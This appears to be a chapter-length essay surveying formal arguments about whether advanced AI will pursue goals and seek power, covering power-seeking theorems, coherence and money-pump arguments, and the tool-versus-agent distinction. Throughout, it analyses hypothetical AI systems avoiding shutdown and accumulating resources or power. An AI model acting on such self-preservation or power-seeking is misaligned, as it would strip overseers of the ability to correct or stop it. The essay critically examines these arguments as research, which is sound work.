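Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

They modeled the problem as a Markov decision process. The world has a finite number of states, and at each step the agent takes an action that moves it to another state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward, with later rewards usually discounted.

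An example simpler than theirs shows how the argument works. A robot can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor that leads to a kitchen and a library, and then stay in either room for ever. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so its brief time in the corridor doesn't matter. The rewards for the three possible end states (off, kitchen and library) are 3, 2 and 1, which can be assigned in six ways. Being off has the highest reward in two of these, and in the other four the robot does best by taking the corridor. If the corridor led to 99 rooms instead of two, the robot would avoid shutdown in 99% of the possible assignments.

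Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by taking a reward function, rearranging its numbers among the states in every possible way, and counting how many arrangements favour each action. They proved that, under certain conditions, if one action keeps open a copy of every option that another does, at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the other. They also proved that agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid a state they can never leave, such as shutdown, if they could end up in several other places. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, a player who stays alive can reach thousands of different outcomes, but one who runs into a ghost is stuck at "game over".

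They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. The corridor with two rooms has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two such numbers.

How far ahead the robot looks also matters. If it cared only about the next state, it would compare shutdown with the corridor itself, and each would be the better choice for half of the possible goals.

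These theorems assume goal-directedness. An optimal policy is by definition one that a perfect reward maximiser would follow, so the proof applies to a real system only if we already have reason to treat it as something like a maximiser. In a footnote to a later version, Turner and colleagues acknowledged that the paper "assumes that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals". They thought this was roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward for winning, and untrue in others. Turner later agreed with a critic that thinking about optimal policies at all had been misguided, but he still found the theorems interesting as results about systems that plan with an internal utility function.

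Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They found the same tendency in a wide range of "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly procedures that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as a utility function. A system that generates a few random plans and picks the best is retargetable, though it may be far from optimal. So convergence doesn't require anything close to perfect maximisation. Grace's robot made of if-then rules has no setting to change, although the process that produced its rules might.

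In their first paper, Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They acknowledged that nobody yet formally understood when power-seeking would disempower other agents.

### Do the theorems apply to trained systems?

Thorstad objects that the vote depends on how we draw the model. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander through but never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the corridor still leads to two rooms, Dreamland gets 98% of the votes. Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy technical fix. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable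 sympathy for this reply, but it abandons counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone might assign a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers gives us a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of arrangements that favour crime, but makes crime hardly any likelier. Similarly, if training has produced a system that accepts shutdown, the many other values we can imagine for it are no evidence that it nearly turned out differently.

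Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that some arrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might still be hard to find one that didn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2024) replied in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that this difficulty needs a separate argument, without which we learn at most that designers should use some judgement. He adds that power in the paper's sense is compatible with benign aims, since an agent that wants to save the whales will also want to be in a good position to save them. Showing that agents tend to avoid shutdown is therefore far from enough to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

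These objections refute any direct inference from a share of possible goals to a probability. They don't affect the switch-off calculation, which doesn't depend on counting possible goals. A system that values its next 99 jobs has a reason to stay on, however many other possible goals would also favor staying on. The difficulty is finding out what a trained system values, if it values anything.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), two DeepMind researchers, had already tried to account for training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They considered only goals compatible with an agent's behaviour in training. They illustrated this with an earlier experiment on the video game CoinRun, in which the agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. Its behaviour was compatible with the goal of reaching either the coin or the end. When the experimenters put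 the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Suppose an agent enters a situation unlike anything in its training and can choose to shut down. It never visited these states in training, so we can rearrange their rewards without affecting how well a goal fits its past behaviour. Any goal that fits that behaviour and makes shutdown the best choice must give shutdown a high reward, because the agent collects that reward only once. If we swap this reward with that of a state the agent can visit repeatedly, the agent does better by staying on. With n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, so avoiding shutdown is best under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit. This is half of them if there is one such state, and 90% if there are nine. A higher discount factor makes the swap work for more states, which raises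 the share.

This partly answers Thorstad's second objection, because it excludes goals that would have led to different behaviour in training. But it still treats all the remaining goals as equally likely. A system that learned to accept shutdown in a thousand familiar situations might well do the same in an unfamiliar one, even though countless other goals would fit its record equally well. Krakovna and Kramar also assumed that rewards are never negative and that the system cannot get back from the new situation to any state from training. The first simplifying assumption they list is that the agent learns a goal during training, but whether advanced AI will do so is the question in dispute in the forecast.

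### Biases rather than guarantees

Gallow asked why an intelligent system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything. Gallow called this a fair concern but assumed, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent called Sia has desires, selected at random from all possible desires. Even on that assumption, Gallow found much less convergence than Bostrom described.

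In a single decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option certain to produce one outcome is worth as much to Sia as that outcome, while an option that gives four outcomes a 25% chance each is worth the average of their values. If those values vary independently and equally, the average varies half as much as a single value. The certain option is therefore more often either the best or the worst available. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia's chances of choosing each of three options were about 38%, 33% and 29%.

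Gallow found two other biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, new technology or resources. If Sia is a very disruptive agent, staying alive may leave more to chance than dying would. Keeping more choices open can overlap with gaining power, but Gallow doesn't regard the two as the same.

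Some people reply that acquiring resources would have so few downsides for a superintelligence that it would take them anyway. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about what the agent wants. That is a fair point against anyone who claims to know nothing about Sia's desires. But developers don't select desires at random. If they train a system to complete jobs and it ends up with a goal, that goal is much more likely to involve completed jobs than to be an arbitrary preference among possible worlds, and a system that values future jobs may well have a reason to survive. Gallow accepts that this kind of doubt about random desires is reasonable. It makes both Gallow's negative findings and the positive theorems weaker guides to trained systems.

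### When does power predict behaviour?

Tarsney used similar tools and reached a more favourable conclusion about convergence. In Tarsney's model, an expected utility maximiser with a randomly generated utility function chooses between positions. A position gives the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will run a small risk to get it. Survival usually counts as a gain in power, because an agent that survives can do nothing and get roughly the result that would have followed its death.

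Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no ranking of every position by power could reliably predict the choices of agents whose goals we don't know. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A "veto" position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A "boost" position lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. So we can't tell which position an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals.

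Tarsney concluded that the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal contains some truth but may have limited predictive use. It is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, where absolute power means the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an expected utility maximiser, so most would be tempted to seek it unless their prospects were already very good or they would lose too much by trying. In a world of many competing parties, where even the strongest can't hope for anything like absolute power, convergence would help us predict relatively little about what AI agents will do. The prediction is therefore strongest for Bostrom's single superintelligence without serious rivals.

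An agent might also intrinsically dislike seeking power, as many people do. Tarsney suggested that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should think it equally likely to like seeking power, so agents might still lean towards power on balance. Developers who had trained a system to avoid seeking power would have some evidence about its preferences, although they might be wrong about whether the training had worked.

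Tarsney described expected utility maximisation as "undeniably a substantive assumption". A common argument for it is that any other kind of agent would be open to sure losses, and that optimisation would eliminate such agents. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument.

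## Do coherence theorems show that capable AI will pursue goals?

Many people have thought that mathematics alone could show that capable machines will pursue goals. Such a proof would be very useful, because markets and training methods are hard to forecast. Omohundro sketched the reasoning in 2007, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in essays from 2015 and 2019. People call it a coherence argument because its central idea is that a capable agent's choices must fit together, or cohere.

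Bales set it out with three premises:

1. An agent that breaks certain rules of consistent choice is exploitable, which means that someone could offer it a series of trades that is sure to leave it worse off.
2. Advanced AI will not be exploitable.
3. Knowing that a system maximises expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, a well-known theorem implies that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. Premise 3 makes this conclusion useful for forecasting. A sound argument of this kind would let us infer from a system's abilities that it will have something to maximise, whatever customers want and however developers train it. Bales thinks all three premises are false as stated, though weaker versions may hold, and adds that Yudkowsky's own views are subtler than this outline.

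### The axioms and the theorem

The rules of consistent choice are four axioms about preferences. Bales treats preferences as dispositions to choose, so an agent prefers A to B if it would choose A when offered both. The options can be certain outcomes or gambles.

*Completeness* means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent, finding each at least as good as the other. *Transitivity* means that if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C.

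*Independence* means that adding the same side chance to two options doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a 60% chance of tea to a 60% chance of coffee, if they will get cocoa otherwise. People often break this axiom when one of the options is certain. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer £1 million for sure to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of £1 million taken away from both options, so under independence anyone who prefers the sure £1 million should also prefer the 11% chance of £1 million.

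*Continuity* means that no outcome is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. It should give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, and keep B if that chance is low enough.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a utility such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. To see where the utilities come from, suppose a traveller prefers a fortnight in Lisbon to a weekend in Leeds, and the weekend to staying at home. We can give Lisbon a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. Some gamble between Lisbon and home will be exactly as attractive to the traveller as the weekend. If that gamble gives a 40% chance of Lisbon, the weekend has a utility of 0.4. Independence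 then lets us replace the weekend with this gamble in any other gamble that includes the weekend. A coin toss between Lisbon and the weekend is therefore as good as a 70% chance of Lisbon and a 30% chance of home, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

The utility function summarizes preferences that the traveller already had. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has described the theorem as a way to compress information. With ten possible outcomes there are infinitely many gambles to compare, but ten numbers are enough to record how the agent would choose between any two gambles. The theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes get high numbers, and it has nothing to do with losing money. To predict anything about AI from the theorem, we need a reason to think that AI will satisfy the axioms.

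### The money pump

Suppose a trader prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with an apple, the trader pays a penny for a banana, another for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The trader agreed to every step but ends up with the same apple and three pence less, and would lose £3 over a hundred rounds.

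Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. The trader's preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity, and the pump is meant to show that this is a costly mistake. A complete case for premise 1 would need a similar argument for each of the other axioms.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Bales and Shah have both pointed out a difficulty with premise 3, which the fruit trades illustrate. Suppose the trader's values depend on the time. A banana is worth 1 just after the first trade, a carrot just after the second, and an apple just after the third. Any other fruit at those times is worth 0, and a penny is worth 0.01. Making all three trades gives a utility of 3 − 0.03 = 2.97, compared with 1.98 for stopping after two trades and 1 for keeping the apple throughout. So the trader who seemed to be throwing money away is maximising utility.

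People often have preferences of this kind. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't used this person as a money pump, because they wanted to be in Paris for a while and then at home.

Shah's version covers every possible system. It defines a utility function that assigns 1 to what the system would do after each possible history and 0 to anything else, so the system maximises the function however it behaves. Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches and one that always picks the option labelled "A".

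Shah's twitching robot counts as an expected utility maximiser, but it has no tendency to protect itself. If it breaks down, the utility function that fits its behaviour is one that assigns the highest utility to breaking down at that moment. A robot that aimed to twitch as much as possible, by contrast, would have a reason to guard its power supply. So if we know only that a future AI system will be a maximiser, we can't predict anything about what it will do unless we also know something about its utility function.

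Shah added that we should have been suspicious of the argument from the start. Without uncertainty, the axioms require little more than transitivity, which means that a machine that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It would be very surprising if we could work out from this alone that the machine will seize power.

### Can an agent break the axioms safely?

Premise 1 also has problems. Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case, according to Bales, is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. This is odd, but the agent gets a little more safety each time, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss. A system that promotes wellbeing might behave like this if it gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people.

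If a swindler offered such a system an infinite benefit for £100, the system would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether spending the £100 elsewhere would do more towards an infinite benefit. The lack of a money pump also weakens the argument only to a limited extent, because mathematicians have models of choice that don't need continuity. Bales worries that these models may be too permissive to be very informative.

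Completeness is a more serious problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of £10 will take whichever pot has £1 added. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither, and might still prefer neither if £1 were added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

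A money pump can exploit agents with gaps. In this example, A is the egg, B is the album, and A− is the egg with a £1 charge. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A, accepts a swap for B, and then accepts a swap for A−. It ends up with the egg it started with and £1 less.

However, its preferences also allowed it to refuse either swap. Thornley suggests that such an agent could follow a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, it would refuse A− and keep the album. It would then be safe from every money pump of this kind and would still have its gap.

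The policy would be a poor defence if it sometimes made the agent choose something it liked less. Thornley proves that this can't happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. The policy could lead to a worse choice only if every later option was worse than something available earlier. An agent that saw this coming would have taken the better option at the start. An agent that couldn't see it coming might still lose money, but we could blame its lack of foresight instead of its preferences.

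If Thornley is right, the case for the other axioms is also weakened, because the money-pump arguments for them in philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book assume completeness. Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro, who left completeness out of his derivation and so treated non-circular preferences as if they formed a full ranking. Money pumps may still count against the fruit trader's circular preferences, but an agent can avoid such preferences without being an expected utility maximiser.

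Thornley also checked the other results cited as coherence theorems and found none that proves premise 1. A "Dutch book" argument, for example, shows that an agent whose credences break the laws of probability can be led into bets that are certain to lose. This constrains the agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. *Let's look for coherence theorems* turns the general claim into a precise statement about games and proves that statement false.

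### Do gaps matter if we only want to predict behaviour?

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model what AI will do, and notes that Thornley was asking instead how AI will actually decide. John Wentworth and David Lorell defend coherence arguments in a similar way in *a simple toy coherence theorem*. They argue that whatever other preferences a system may have, it usually has revealed preferences, which we can infer from its choices, and that coherence arguments apply to those.

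But choices can reveal a gap too. Suppose someone always takes the egg with an extra £1 over the plain egg, but chooses the album about half the time against either of them. Someone indifferent between the plain egg and the album would always take the egg with £1 over the album. So having to choose doesn't guarantee that an agent's preferences are complete.

We can describe Thornley's agent as having complete preferences if we treat "A− after turning down A" as a different outcome from "A− when nothing better was ever available". But the same move turned the fruit trader into a perfect maximiser. The more of an agent's history we build into the outcomes, the easier it is for the agent to satisfy the axioms, and the less we learn from knowing that it satisfies them.

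Economists have long had doubts about completeness. Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, in a line quoted by *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026). That paper represents incomplete preferences with a family of utility functions instead of one. In the simplest models of this type, an agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the family ranks it higher. One function might rank the egg above the album and another the album above the egg, while both rank the egg with £1 above the egg without it. A capable system could have orderly preferences of this kind without a single quantity to maximise.

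Current methods for training AI tend to hide such gaps in preferences. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the people who supply preference data generally have to pick one of two alternatives and can't answer that the two can't be compared. A fully rational person with several values may then look irrational. Developers who rely on such data could easily conclude that people's preferences are complete, when that appearance comes partly from forcing them to choose.

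Other recent work still starts from the axioms. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a formal study of AI and human override, assumes that the agent is goal-directed and that its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. This is a legitimate way to study what such an agent would do, but the assumptions can't be evidence that anyone will build one.

### Would advanced AI bother to be unexploitable?

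Even if inconsistent preferences did expose an agent to sure losses, an advanced AI might keep some of those preferences. The case for premise 2 is that developers will work very hard to make AI competent, competition will remove weaker systems, and AI will help improve later AI. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, these pressures should eliminate them. Yudkowsky added that people are unlikely to notice inconsistencies in a system much smarter than they are, because the system could notice and correct them first.

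Bales replies with the example of company boards. Companies face fierce competition, but many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's own preferences are consistent. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows.

| Director | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Pay a dividend | Build a factory | Buy a rival |
| Bob | Build a factory | Buy a rival | Pay a dividend |
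| Carol | Buy a rival | Pay a dividend | Build a factory |

Alice and Bob prefer the factory to the rival, Bob and Carol prefer the rival to the dividend, and Carol and Alice prefer the dividend to the factory. Each pair outvotes the third member, so the board's preferences are circular, like the fruit trader's. Companies still use majority voting, presumably because people rarely exploit the circle or because the benefits of voting outweigh the risk. Democracies can also cycle between policies as governments change, and they survive among hostile competitors.

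Bales doesn't regard these examples as decisive, but they do show that an institution can succeed under heavy competition and still be exploitable in principle. Some evidence also comes from biology, where humans violate the axioms in various ways while many less intelligent animals at least roughly satisfy them. One possible reason is that more intelligent creatures notice finer distinctions and have more complicated preferences, so they have more to keep consistent.

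The benefits of perfect consistency are also smaller than they first appear. A money pump costs an agent nothing unless somebody operates it, and that person has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right things to trade. People usually take advantage of each other by other means, such as fraud, threats or knowing more about the stock market, and an AI system that satisfied every axiom could still be exploited in these ways.

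Wentworth and Lorell call the objection that no one is around to exploit an inconsistent agent a common misunderstanding. They think the world constantly presents choices, and such an agent can waste its resources without an adversary. Bales accepts that this happens, but thinks it supports only a limited kind of immunity to such losses, which would probably arise naturally. In Bales's view, a system would have reason to remove all its weaknesses only if an adversary might be hunting for them.

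Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that could have gone into something more useful, such as a better understanding of finance. And exact expected utility calculations are impossible for any agent with a detailed picture of the world. Just 30 yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion possible states. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical theory. A system can use approximations or a coarser description, but it then loses some accuracy or detail.

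The last drawback Bales describes concerns AI systems that help design their successors. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can make its successor consistent by reversing the last of these preferences, so that the successor prefers A to C. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A, which makes things worse by the original system's preferences.

Bales thinks a weaker version of premise 2 may hold, in which pressure for competence makes AI less exploitable than it would otherwise be, especially in situations that it meets often and where exploitation is a real danger. A system might be almost perfectly consistent when bargaining with people and much less so elsewhere.

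### Restricting what the agent values

The obvious repair to premise 3 is to limit the utility functions we allow. If the fruit trader cares only about the fruit and money in hand at the end, and prefers more money to less, then paying three pence to get the same apple back is a mistake after all. Bales suggests looking for such limits by studying how developers train present systems, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have fairly simple goals. If we could also show that AI systems will have wide, long-lasting goals, we could expect them to seek resources and survival. But the coherence argument was appealing because it seemed to require no knowledge of AI systems' training or goals.

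Wentworth and Lorell's theorem shows exactly how much a restriction can achieve. They consider a system that moves through a series of states, with no element of chance, and stops at a fixed final time T. Only the final state has any value. The value of being in an earlier state is therefore the value of the best final state that the system can still reach from it, which we can calculate one step at a time by working backwards:

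V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the system can reach next

Now imagine a robot that always stays where it is, in a house where every room is one step from every other. If it starts in the kitchen, it could move to the library but doesn't, so for its behaviour to be optimal, the kitchen must be worth at least as much to it as the library. If it starts in the library, it stays there too, so the library must be worth at least as much as the kitchen. The same reasoning applies to every pair of rooms, so the robot's behaviour is optimal only if all the rooms are worth the same to it.

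The full theorem generalises this example. If a system sometimes chooses one final state over another and sometimes does the reverse, its behaviour is optimal only if the two are equally valuable. When a chain of such reversals links all the final states, the system can't be optimising for any of them. Any other pattern of behaviour is optimal for at least one set of unequal values.

This answers the claim that coherence is always trivial. Coherence is trivial if we can attach value to every step along the way, as Shah's construction does, and *Coherence of Caches and Agents* makes a similar point about short-term outcomes. It stops being trivial when the system acts now for the sake of something later. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence arguments apply to systems whose long-range objectives dominate their short-range ones. They expect the result to survive small departures from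 perfect optimisation, but say their proof fails if the system is unsure which state it is in, as any real system would be.

A commenter noticed another limit. If a system always starts in the same state, and only one path leads to each final state, we can explain any path by saying that the system wanted to end where it did. We need to see what it would do from several starting states before we can call its behaviour incoherent.

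We can use the theorem to test whether a system is directed at distant outcomes, and the robot that stays in its room fails, but the theorem is no reason to expect future AI to pass. Another commenter on Shah's argument divided the case for danger into two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for which we still need a reason. The second is that an extremely capable agent that cares about outcomes will show dangerous instrumental convergence. Coherence results can help only with the second part. This commenter strongly expects future AI to care about outcomes for many reasons, including how people train it, but accepts that no theorem guarantees it.

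Defenders of the original argument have also appealed to training. Almost any training environment that scores later results will penalise strategies that run in circles, so a preference for circular trades for their own sake is unlikely to survive. This argument is reasonable and may turn out to be strong, but it depends on how developers score AI systems, which a theorem about preferences doesn't cover. *Math for AI safety* notes that reinforcement learning explicitly builds an objective into training, but says that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training is still missing and would be an important advance.

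Coherence alone does not imply instrumental convergence, because a system can satisfy all four axioms and have preferences only about its current task. In the calculation about being switched off, a system with only one job left did worse by interfering with its operators. Making its preferences more coherent would not change that result, because it would still have only one job left.

### When is "maximiser" the best description?

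Ronny Fernandez suggested a different repair. Any system can be described as an expected utility maximiser, but for some systems this is a terrible way to predict what they will do. To predict the twitching robot, we could write a short program that prints "twitch" over and over, or one that models the whole universe, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and gives the highest score to whatever the robot actually does. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate. The description is useful for a chess program, because looking for a good move is a better way to predict its next move than tracing its code by hand.

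Fernandez therefore proposed calling a system goal-directed when modelling it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. He expected this to hold for most systems more intelligent than us, and thought we should expect such systems to pursue convergent goals.

Shah objected that this may reflect our own ignorance more than anything about the machine. Some of Shah's relatives talk as if their laptops had goals, which may be the best model they have, but they needn't worry about a laptop taking over the world. Fernandez replied that his definition was not meant to pick out only dangerous systems. He said that a mouse is an agent too, and that a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it becomes a more powerful optimiser.

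The definition is also hard to use in a forecast. To find out whether a proposed AI system is best modelled as a maximiser, we would have to know a good deal about how it behaves, and with that knowledge we could ask directly whether it would deceive people or gather resources. *The Veto Variable* points to recent measures of goal-directedness that compare behaviour with particular candidate utility functions. These make the comparison more precise, but a high score shows only that the system behaves much like a maximiser of some function, not that the function is the system's own. The measures also can't be applied to a machine that doesn't exist yet, because there is no behaviour to measure.

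### Coherence as a force

Grace replied to Shah that the debate had paid too much attention to logical implication. Coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some kinds more likely than others.

Grace argued that whether a system is coherent depends on what happens inside it as well as on what it does. For example, two parked cars might each hold a couple. One couple is happy spending time together there. The other can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so neither person will let the car leave. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, an observer could say that a twitching creature wants exactly those twitches, but if it has conflicting urges and can notice and change them, it may still become more coherent.

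Grace's more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership to add some morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership without the morning classes. We can invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the assistant actually wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two. Its makers also have a reason to correct or replace it, and competitors may win its customers if it doesn't improve.

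Grace thinks that such reforms usually make a system more goal-directed. Suppose a creature treats a red ball as worth anything from 10 to 15 blue balls, depending on the occasion. It is much more likely to settle on a rate of 12 blue balls than to come to value one particular sequence of trades. It then stops losing balls on trades that cancel each other out. A company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different priorities wastes effort in a similar way, and it would make more progress on almost any set of priorities if it kept to one.

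AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists four conditions for a system to correct itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, which is hard if the problem lies in how all its preferences fit together. The likely losses must be large enough to be worth its attention. The prospect of loss must motivate it to become more coherent, and it must be able to change its own preferences. If any condition fails, the pressure to become coherent may have no effect unless someone outside the system steps in.

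A system that keeps losing money in one particular way may also have a simpler remedy than changing its preferences, which is to adopt a rule against that kind of trade. Thornley's policy of never accepting something worse than an option already turned down is a very general rule of this sort. Each such rule gives the system less reason to change its preferences.

### Replies to Grace

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that Grace had not explained what it means for a real system to be coherent. Shah's objection works because we can read almost any preferences into behaviour. Grace avoided this objection by appealing to internal preferences, but then tentatively defined these by a system's tendency to favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, and that tendency is itself a kind of behaviour.

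Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points run out. We could prove theorems about health points, and they obviously have something to do with real health. But a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Ngo thinks people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities are making the same mistake. Another commenter replied that a proof that doctors should use something like health points when deciding whom to treat first would still be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that such a system could be useful for that purpose, but he objects to using utility to explain how a mind works. Forecasters who want to know whether training will produce goals need some idea of how the resulting system works.

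Shah's reply narrowed the disagreement by granting that coherence arguments work if we assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are fairly simple. But that assumes goal-directedness from the start. Shah disputed the idea that rationality requires a superintelligent system to care about something. Shah thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system would not care about anything, and questioned whether GPT-3 did.

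After Grace distinguished systems with weak goals from systems with strong ones, she and Shah found that they largely agreed. Coherence may help turn weak goals into strong ones, but it probably has no effect on a system with no goals, and neither of them knew how strong the effect was in between. Shah thought the existing arguments were relatively weak on the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals.

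Grace pointed out a difficulty even with the later step. Suppose a creature is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will trade $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, and so lose a dollar. Since it considers each trade fair, it could conclude that $1 is worth the same as $2 and that it has lost nothing. This would be as reasonable for it as the conclusion we would expect, that it should reform its preferences. By repeating the reasoning, it could conclude that all sums of money are worth the same, and it would then have no more reason to become coherent than to become less so.

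Grace noticed that people who find a contradiction in their preferences don't decide that everything is equally valuable, and that they seem to become more coherent with time. So something other than the bare logic of money pumps pushes people towards coherence. Whether an AI system would have anything similar depends on its design. The push is evidently not overwhelming, since Grace observes that humans are still incoherent about Allais's puzzle after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. Computers have sometimes developed much faster than that, so this isn't strong evidence that AI will be slow to change.

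Developers could also apply pressure towards coherence deliberately. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using theorems of this kind to evaluate AI models and to regularise them, or push them towards consistency during training. One test checks whether a model's probabilities would leave it open to a Dutch book, and another checks whether its choices from a limited budget are consistent with maximising some utility function. The tests are easy to apply because they don't require anyone to know the right answers. If developers adopt such methods, models may become more coherent without noticing or caring about their own inconsistencies. But a model could pass both tests by answering questions consistently, without pursuing anything between questions.

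### How much can this add to a forecast?

Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI, but that the theorem is no reason to believe this. In Shah's view, anyone who was 99% confident because of the theorem alone should become less confident, but those with other reasons may not need to change their minds much.

Invented figures can show how pressure towards coherence would affect a forecast. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that advanced AI systems will have at least weak, lasting goals about the world, and a 50% chance that such goals would become strong without this pressure. The probability of strongly goal-directed systems is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. If the pressure raises the second figure to 70%, the total rises to 28%. If the pressure makes such goals certain to become strong, the total is 40%, the maximum unless systems without goals can somehow acquire them later.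 Nobody has measured how large the increase would really be. The 40% has to be estimated from evidence about what people will want AI to do and what training will produce.

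## Could AI services do the work without goal-directed agents?

People who pay for a new drug, a translation or a bridge design want the result and may not care whether the machine that produced it has lasting goals of its own. If a collection of limited systems could supply everything a superintelligent agent could, developers would have much less reason to build the agent, and the premise that advanced AI will be goal-directed would be harder to defend.

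### Tools that only show their answers

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an early version of this idea in a May 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that the institute neglected the difference between "tool" AI and "agent" AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that section, opens with his main example, Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, and shows the driver the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick the driver into taking a particular road.

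In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool displays it with its likely effects and the main alternatives. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from what follows, so they could set up most programs as tools. Karnofsky thought that the default picture of very general AI should also be a tool.

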